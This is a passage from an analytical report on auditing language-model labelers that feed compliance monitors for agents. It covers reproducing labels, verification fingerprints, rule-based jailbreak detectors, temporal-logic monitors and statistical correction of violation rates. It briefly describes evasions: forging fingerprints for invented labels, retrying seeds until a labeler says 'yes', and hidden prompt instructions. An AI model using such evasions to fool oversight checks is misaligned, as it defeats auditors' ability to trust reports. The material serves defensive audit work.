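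Even the right version of a model can behave differently depending on how it is run. Karvonen and colleagues describe a weeks-long bug in Anthropic's service that kept the system from choosing some of the most likely tokens. Such a bug could have made a labeler record "yes" for a message it would otherwise almost always label "no". If an auditor reran the labeler after the fix and got "no", it would look as though the company had invented the original label. Karvonen and colleagues also cite a test of companies that served Kimi K2, an open-weight model. Some companies' versions were only 61% to 72% similar to the reference version in how they called tools.

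If the provider gives notice before retiring a model, the company can rerun the pivotal labels in recent conversations 20 times each and store the answers. It can also have the old and new models label the same few hundred messages while both are available, which shows how often a later relabel would disagree for reasons unrelated to the disputed conversation. Neither step replaces a rerun by an independent auditor, but both give the auditor some evidence.

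An open-weight labeler avoids most of this problem, because nobody can withdraw a copy the company has saved. For a hosted model, the developer's promise to preserve the weights would help only if the developer also let auditors run them.

### Checking that a model produced the recorded label

Sometimes an auditor has the weights but can't reproduce the original arithmetic exactly, perhaps because the company used different GPUs. The auditor can still ask whether the named model could plausibly have produced the recorded output. Karvonen and colleagues developed a method called Token-DiFR for this:

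1. The auditor puts the prompt and the recorded output through the model in a single pass. This gives the model's scores at every position and takes less time than writing the output again.
2. The auditor uses the original seed to recreate the random numbers that the software added to the scores. At each position, the token with the highest total is the one the auditor's copy would have chosen.
3. If the recorded token is the same, its divergence is zero. Otherwise, the divergence is the gap between the two totals.
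4. The auditor averages the divergence over many tokens and compares the result with averages from trusted runs of the same model.

For one token, the divergence is

δ = (ℓ[a] + T · g[a]) − (ℓ[r] + T · g[r])

Here a is the token the auditor's copy would have chosen, r is the recorded token, ℓ is the model's score for a token, g is the random number the seed produces for that token, and T is the temperature.

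At step 2, "Yes" has a probability of 0.61 and "No" has 0.38, so the score for "Yes" is higher by ln(0.61 / 0.38), or 0.47. If the temperature is 1 and the seed adds 0.1 to "Yes" and 0.9 to "No", then "No" wins by 0.9 − (0.47 + 0.1), or 0.33. A recorded "Yes" would have a divergence of 0.33, and the auditor would have to decide whether rounding could explain it.

In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, two copies of the same model run with the same seed produced matching tokens over 98% of the time. Comparing tokens could detect almost perfectly, within 300 tokens, that a provider was using a model compressed to 4 bits per weight. Smaller changes typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect, because a slightly altered model still produces the same token most of the time.

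A single one-word label is therefore not enough to tell whether the company used the right model. The 2,000 labels from a long trace might be enough to detect a large change, but they would probably be less informative than the chatbot conversations in the tests, because almost any model will answer "no" when a message plainly doesn't accept anything. An invented "yes" on such a message might still stand out on its own, because its score would be far below the score for "no".

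The auditor also has to decide how much difference to tolerate. When Karvonen and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B with different server software, its outputs diverged about as much as when they compressed part of its working memory. They leave it to users to decide whether a difference of that size is harmless noise. If the auditor tolerates it, they may miss a company that used a slightly different labeler. A stricter auditor may wrongly accuse a company that only used different server software.

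Token-DiFR needs the model's weights, the details of how the software samples tokens, and either the seed or a temperature of zero. Outsiders can't use it on closed models, though a developer could use it to check its own service. Anyone can test a provider of an open-weight model by sending requests at temperature zero, but a dishonest provider could run the correct model for those requests and a cheaper one for the rest.

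*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method that doesn't need the seed. While the model runs, the server saves a fingerprint that encodes the 128 largest values in the last layer, which rounding affects less than the small ones. The fingerprint takes up 258 bytes for every 32 new tokens. The auditor later runs the same text through the model and checks whether the values are close enough to those in the fingerprint.

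In tests by Ong and colleagues, the method accepted every genuine output across two types of GPU and several ways of doing the calculations. It rejected every output from the wrong model or an altered prompt, including a prompt with a short hidden instruction to praise tacos. The method could therefore help catch a company that secretly told its labeler to treat impatient replies as consent. But Ong and colleagues warn that slight changes to a prompt or model are much harder to detect, and Karvonen and colleagues found that the method had trouble with some forms of compression.

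A fingerprint can't show that a label was invented. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a provider could write any text, run the model over it and save a valid fingerprint. If a company did this with the word "yes", the fingerprint would prove that the model had processed the word, but not that it had generated it. Karvonen and colleagues' own fingerprint method needs less storage but has the same limitation. Fingerprints also have to exist before a dispute begins, so they can't help with old labels that a company stored without them.

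Token-DiFR checks how the software selected the label, but a company could still try different seeds until the labeler output "yes". The company should therefore commit in advance to a rule for choosing seeds, such as computing each one from the trace and step numbers.

Cryptographic proofs could in principle let a provider show that it ran a particular model without revealing the weights. Karvonen and colleagues cite zkLLM, which needed 986 seconds of preparation and 803 seconds to create a proof for one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a 2,000-token answer would take weeks, but a one-word label would take about half an hour, which might be acceptable for a single pivotal label in an expensive dispute. The provider would have to run the labeler in a form that works with the proof system, which can make the model worse.

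### Labelers that use fixed rules

A company can avoid these problems by labeling with ordinary code, as long as it keeps the code and the trace. SpecGuard, a system by Li and colleagues, shows to what extent ordinary code can label free text. It looks for conversations in which a user gradually persuades a chatbot to help with something harmful.

SpecGuard starts with 52 text matchers, which search for features such as a dangerous subject, a request for instructions or a refusal. Each match records who wrote the text, what was matched and where. Six further matchers search for relations between messages. For example, "continue" counts as a continuation of a harmful request only if an earlier message contained a request of the same kind. Fixed conditions then convert the matches into 15 atomic propositions, which the monitor checks against ten temporal rules. One rule raises an alarm if the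 user states a harmful aim and, in the next exchange, asks the chatbot to continue and gets a substantive answer.

SpecGuard labels conversations without a language model, so the same conversation always gets the same labels. Li and colleagues processed 17,913 exchanges in about four minutes on an Apple M4 processor. Each alarm includes a witness that identifies the rule, the exchanges, the propositions and the matched text. SpecGuard checks this witness against the stored rule and trace before it reports a violation.

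In one test, all 1,652 witnesses from 995 alarms passed this check. This shows that the monitor handles propositions correctly. But the traces were random sequences of propositions, so the test didn't measure how well the matchers turn messages into propositions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their formal guarantees don't cover mistakes in that step.

Those mistakes contribute to SpecGuard's error rates on real benchmarks, and rerunning it would reproduce the same errors. It wrongly raised an alarm for 2.8% of harmless conversations in a Chinese benchmark and 10.7% in its English counterpart, or about 175 of 1,634. In a third benchmark, it missed 9.3% of the attacks. SpecGuard still had the best overall balance of the five systems tested.

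A shop could write similar rules for "accepted". The code might return "yes" if the agent has just mentioned the fee and the customer's reply contains a phrase of agreement and no refusal. "Fine, whatever, just do it" would always get a "yes", because of "fine" and "do it". So would "fine, but you can forget about the fee", unless the code's author had listed "forget about" as a refusal. The code would also miss any agreement its author hadn't listed, and it couldn't recognize sarcasm from the words alone.

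At least the auditor and the customer could see why the code returned "yes". If they persuaded the shop to change the rule, the new version could relabel thousands of old conversations within minutes. A language model's prompt is also easy to read, but nobody can tell from it alone how the model will label an unusual message.

The rules in *AgentLTL* refer to recorded tool calls and avoid free text almost entirely. The propositions can also count calls, and developers can add their own yes-or-no functions, such as a check that a number is even. If one of these functions called a language model, its answers could vary between runs.

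For questions about software code, the framework does check whether each file name, identifier and number in an agent's written answer appears in the tool results. It uses text patterns to find them in the answer. This catches file names the agent invented. But an answer that puts a function in the wrong file can pass if both names appear somewhere in the results, which is why *AgentLTL* scores correctness separately. The check can also reject a correct answer. If an agent looked up a $20 item and a $5 fee and told the customer the total was $25, the answer would fail unless 25 also appeared in a tool result.

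*AgentLTL* couldn't label "fine, whatever, just do it", because customer messages aren't part of its trace. A shop that wanted to use it would have to turn the acceptance into a tool call, for example by showing the customer a button that says "Accept the $5 fee". The button would create a record with the order number and the amount. Code could then check that the refund call came later and had the same order number, without anyone having to interpret the customer's words. Some customers would find the extra click annoying, and the shop would still need another labeler for refunds agreed by phone or email.

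## Whether a repeatable label is a correct label

A labeler that always labels "fine, whatever, just do it" as consent gives the same label on every rerun, even if the customer skipped the sentence about the fee. Reruns provide evidence about accuracy only when their labels differ. If a message has a correct label, a labeler that answers "yes" 70% of the time is wrong about that message at least 30% of the time.

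### Consistent judges that are often wrong

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured both repeatability and correctness in the same models. They had 21 language models from nine providers make about 541,000 judgments at temperature zero, comparing pairs of answers from three benchmarks. For 16 or 17 of the models (the paper gives both numbers), they also repeated each comparison three to five times with caching turned off.

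The clearest results come from JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs labeled for objective correctness. The table shows five of the judges. The first column of numbers gives Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between repeated runs, corrected for chance, and the second gives Cohen's kappa.

| Judge | Agreement with its own reruns | Agreement with the correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.979 | 0.289 |
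| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.978 | 0.841 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.974 | 0.875 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.892 | 0.283 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.878 | 0.715 |

An auditor who only reran these judges couldn't tell Qwen 3 8B from Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Qwen picked the correct answer 64.5% of the time, when guessing would get about 50%. MiniMax M2.7 gave different answers when rerun much more often than Qwen did, but it was far more accurate.

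Part of Qwen's problem was a bias toward one position. On MT-Bench, it had the highest rerun agreement of any judge (0.992), but answers in one position won about 69% of the time, even though each pair appeared in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a rerun agreement of 0.988 and a milder position bias. Norman and colleagues call this the "consistency–bias paradox", but a judge that always picked the first answer would also have perfect rerun agreement.

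A labeler that reads only one message can't have position bias, but it may be just as consistently biased toward answering "yes". An auditor could check for this by asking both whether the message accepts the fee and whether it fails to accept the fee. If the labeler answers "yes" to both questions, at least one answer is wrong.

The paper's warning about raw agreement is less convincing. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched human preferences 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.511. Norman and colleagues attribute such gaps to a chance agreement of about one third, but with that much chance agreement, 84.9% would give a kappa of 0.77. The 84.9% leaves out pairs that people called ties, which probably explains much of the remaining gap between 0.77 and 0.511.

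### Rewriting the rule at each step

A monitor can't correct a labeler's consistent mistakes, as the method by Alamdari and colleagues illustrates. They call it TRAC, for Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance. Where the refund monitor moves between fixed states, TRAC rewrites the formula after every step, so that the new formula describes what the rest of the trace still has to do. This is called progression. For "always" and "eventually", the rewriting rules are

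prg(**G** φ, S) = prg(φ, S) and **G** φ

prg(**F** φ, S) = prg(φ, S) or **F** φ

S is the set of propositions labeled true at the current step, and prg(φ, S) is what remains of φ after that step. If the rule is G(invoice → F paid), the arrival of an unpaid invoice changes the formula to "F paid, and G(invoice → F paid)", which adds one outstanding payment to the original rule. The extra part disappears once a step is labeled "paid". An auditor can read the outstanding duties from the formula and add another rule without rebuilding the monitor.

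TRAC's formulas have no "once" operator, but they do have "until", written U. The refund rule can therefore become

(not refund U accepted) or G(not refund)

The formula means that no refund happens until the customer has accepted, or no refund ever happens. In the refund example, step 1 leaves the formula unchanged. The "yes" at step 2 turns it into "true", and TRAC reports "satisfied". If the labeler answers "no" instead, the formula stays the same until the refund call turns it into "false".

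Whenever the formula changes, TRAC adds the step number, the text, the labels and the new formula to the witness. For the "satisfied" verdict, the witness contains only step 2, which is the message a person should read. If the labeler misses the acceptance, the formula changes only at step 4, and the witness shows the refund call but not the mislabeled message. So someone checking a reported violation has to read the earlier messages as well.

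Alamdari and colleagues prove that no continuation of the trace can reverse a "violated" or "satisfied" verdict. Progression sometimes leaves a verdict undecided when the formula is already certain to be violated or satisfied, but they cite an argument that this seldom happens with real rules.

The theorem assumes a perfect labeler. If a labeler is 98% accurate and its errors are independent, the chance that 100 labels are all correct is only 13%. The verdict can still be correct if the wrong labels don't change it, but the theorem no longer guarantees this.

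### Starting again after a verdict

Basic TRAC stops being useful after its first definite verdict, because a formula can't change once it is "true" or "false". One labeling error could therefore mark a long log as violating the formula and hide everything that came later. Alamdari and colleagues give this as one reason for a second version, TRAC with Reset. After each "violated" or "satisfied" verdict, it restores the original formula, empties the witness and continues. This lets an auditor count violations and judge whether an agent complies reasonably well.

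A reset doesn't correct the wrong label, and it can change what the rule means. With the refund formula above, the monitor returns "satisfied" after the acceptance at step 2 and resets. The reset erases the record of the acceptance, so the monitor reports a violation when the refund call arrives at step 4. A designer could prevent this by resetting only after violations, or by using a proposition that stays true, such as "the customer has accepted the fee by now".

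### How TRAC compared with models reading whole logs

Alamdari and colleagues tested the reset version in three simulated environments. In IPC-Trucks, agents planned the delivery of 20 packages under 27 rules, such as delivering package 3 before package 2. In TextWorld, they cooked a meal under four rules. In ScienceWorld, they used a thermometer under five rules, one of which required measuring a substance's temperature before putting it in a box. The agents knew the rules but sometimes broke them.

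The researchers then audited the same logs in four ways:

- A language model read the log and the rules in English and listed the violations.
- The model did the same after seeing one to three examples of compliance or violation for each rule.
- The model also received the true propositions at every step.
- A language model labeled each step, and TRAC evaluated the formulas.

All the models ran at a temperature of 0.2. Each method's F1 score is an average over 40 runs. TRAC produced the reference verdicts using the exact labels from the simulation.

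TRAC with a model as labeler consistently scored highest. Even with small labelers, it did better than the largest models judging whole logs. Giving the judges the true propositions didn't reliably help, so at least part of their difficulty was following the order of events. In a separate test on invented traces, smaller models began to fail at a simple "A, then later B" rule when the two events were about ten steps apart. Frontier models handled that rule well but got worse on a more complex one.

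The comparison favors TRAC somewhat, because the reference verdicts use the same formulas and monitor as TRAC. TRAC can therefore lose points only through wrong labels, while a judge can also lose them by interpreting an English rule differently or by reporting a violation at another step. Under one TextWorld rule, for example, if the agent takes a knife and doesn't use it within four steps, the violation belongs to the fourth step. The models were also older, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and current models may be better at reading whole logs.

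The labelers' own accuracy was as follows:

| Labeler | IPC-Trucks | TextWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Alamdari and colleagues describe the models as very effective labelers. That is fair for two of the environments, but in IPC-Trucks more than one label in five was wrong. TRAC still beat the judges there, presumably because many of those errors didn't affect a verdict. The propositions were also mostly about actions and physical facts, such as whether a package was on the truck, which are probably easier to label than whether an annoyed customer agreed to a fee.

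### Mistakes that models share

All six models scored between 0.77 and 0.79 in IPC-Trucks, although they range from a small open-weight model to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Stronger models should make fewer random errors, so the near-identical scores may mean that all six got the same labels wrong, perhaps because the prompt left out something about the state of the truck. This is an inference from the table, since Alamdari and colleagues don't report how much the models' errors overlapped, and equal accuracy doesn't prove that they did.

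Whether two models make the same errors would matter a great deal to an auditor who relabels a trace with a second model. If both models are 78% accurate and their errors are independent, they will agree on about 66% of yes-or-no labels. If they make exactly the same errors, they will agree on every label, but 22% of the labels will still be wrong.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often models make the same mistakes, comparing 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. If two models picked wrong answers at random, they would agree on a third of the questions they both got wrong, but one pair of related models agreed on 97% of them. Models from the same developer agreed more on their errors, and so did more accurate models, so choosing two highly accurate labelers doesn't remove the problem of shared errors.

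When two labelers both get a yes-or-no label wrong, they give the same answer, so they will agree on a wrong label whenever they fail on the same message. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1% of the total. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Many of the shared errors came from choosing "contradiction" too often. Labelers could overuse "accepted" in the same way.

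A standard formula converts the average correlation between judges' errors, ρ, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For these nine judges, ρ was 0.391, which makes them equivalent to 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found a lower average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

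Voting across models can produce less accurate labels than using the best model alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote could not identify which one.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes that judges share. For customer conversations, that means having people read some of them.

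### Correcting a violation rate

When there are too many conversations to read, such as 10,000, people can read a sample and use it to correct the rate calculated from the model's labels for the full set. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this method in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models.

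The correction needs two error rates for the audit as a whole. Its sensitivity, Se, is the share of traces with a violation that it flags. Its specificity, Sp, is the share of compliant traces that it doesn't flag. The labeler's error rates on single messages won't do, because one wrong label may leave the verdict unchanged or reverse it. If θ is the true share of traces with a violation, the share that the audit flags is

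p = θ · Se + (1 − θ) · (1 − Sp)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Suppose the audit flags 12% of traces, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The corrected rate is

(0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.85 = 8.2%

About 82 of every 1,000 traces broke the rule. The audit flags 74 of those and 46 of the 918 compliant traces, for a total of 120, or 12%. A company that reported this uncorrected rate would overstate its violations by almost half.

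Lee and colleagues also give a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the error rates. In 10,000 simulated evaluations for each setting they tried, this interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while an interval based on the uncorrected rate almost never did. If people had read 100 traces with violations and 100 without for the audit above, the interval would run from about 2% to 12%, even if the model had labeled 10,000 traces.

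Human reviewers' time might be better spent on a random sample. If they read 200 random traces and find 16 violations, their labels alone give an interval of about 5% to 13%. Using the same 200 traces to correct a model judge's 10,000 verdicts gives about 4% to 13%, so the verdicts don't improve the estimate. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction helps, which depends on the judge's accuracy and the true rate. None of the seven judges they tested on one chatbot benchmark was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

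The correction is more attractive if the company can reuse the error rates each month. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays unbiased when the violation rate changes, as long as sensitivity and specificity don't. Some newer corrections don't stay unbiased under these conditions. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) makes a similar point about reusing error rates across the models being judged. A company that updates its agent should still check a new sample, since the new agent's violations may be harder to spot.

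### Where the correction fails

The formula divides by Se + Sp − 1, so it works badly for a weak audit. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula and has to exclude the case where this divisor is zero. If sensitivity is 0.6 and specificity is 0.5, the divisor is 0.1, and each extra percentage point of flagged traces raises the estimate by ten percentage points.

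Rare violations cause a different problem. If the audit in the example flagged only 4% of traces, the corrected rate would be negative, because a labeler with a specificity of 0.95 should flag at least 5%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that when one item in 1,000 breaks a policy, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the flags false. It also warns that the correction is inaccurate if the labeler makes more errors on high-risk content than on the sample people checked.

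Researchers often have to assume that error rates measured on a checked sample also apply to other data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrects a model's classifications of 65,704 pairs from reviews of scientific papers, using a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94. The checked sample contained no pairs in which both reviewers were human, but the paper applies the rates to those pairs too and calls this "a plausible but untested assumption".

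*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) points out that a larger sample doesn't remove the need for such an assumption. It also finds that 48 checked items per group are too few for a precise result, and it doesn't assume that sensitivity is 100% just because the sample contained no misses. If an audit flags all 16 violations that people find, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 79%.

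If an audit flags nothing, its result can't be corrected, because the correction formula gives zero or less whatever the error rates are. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a coffee brand's ordering agent that needed the customer's explicit confirmation before placing an order. In 100 test conversations, the automated check flagged no failures, while a person reading the same conversations confirmed 23 defects.

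The language model had often flagged the problems. For 125 of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug, and 114 of those notes concerned the confirmation step or the shopping cart. But its scoring form had no category for such defects, so 113 of the 114 went under "brand voice". The final check did not use these scores and failed a conversation only for technical faults or a few fixed tests. Rerunning it would have produced the same clean result. The study covers one company and generated conversations, so the numbers may not apply elsewhere, but a company could easily build the same fault into a refund audit.

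Human readers also miss defects. Two annotators independently read 80 of the conversations and agreed on 72, but one found defects in 15 conversations and the other in nine. In seven of the eight disagreements, one annotator had missed a real defect. If human readers overlook the same violations as the labeler, the measured sensitivity will be too high and the corrected rate too low.

### One refund among thousands

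Even an exact violation rate wouldn't settle the dispute over one refund. In the example with 12% flagged, about 74 of every 120 flagged traces broke the rule, but the formula uses only totals, so it can't identify which ones.

The company's refund received the verdict "satisfied", so it would be among the 880 unflagged traces in every 1,000. About eight of those broke the rule, which is an average error rate of less than 1%. The risk is probably much higher when the customer wrote "fine, whatever, just do it", because the average covers many conversations in which the customer wrote something like "Yes, I accept the fee". To tell this customer how likely a mistake is, the company needs evidence about this trace's own labels.
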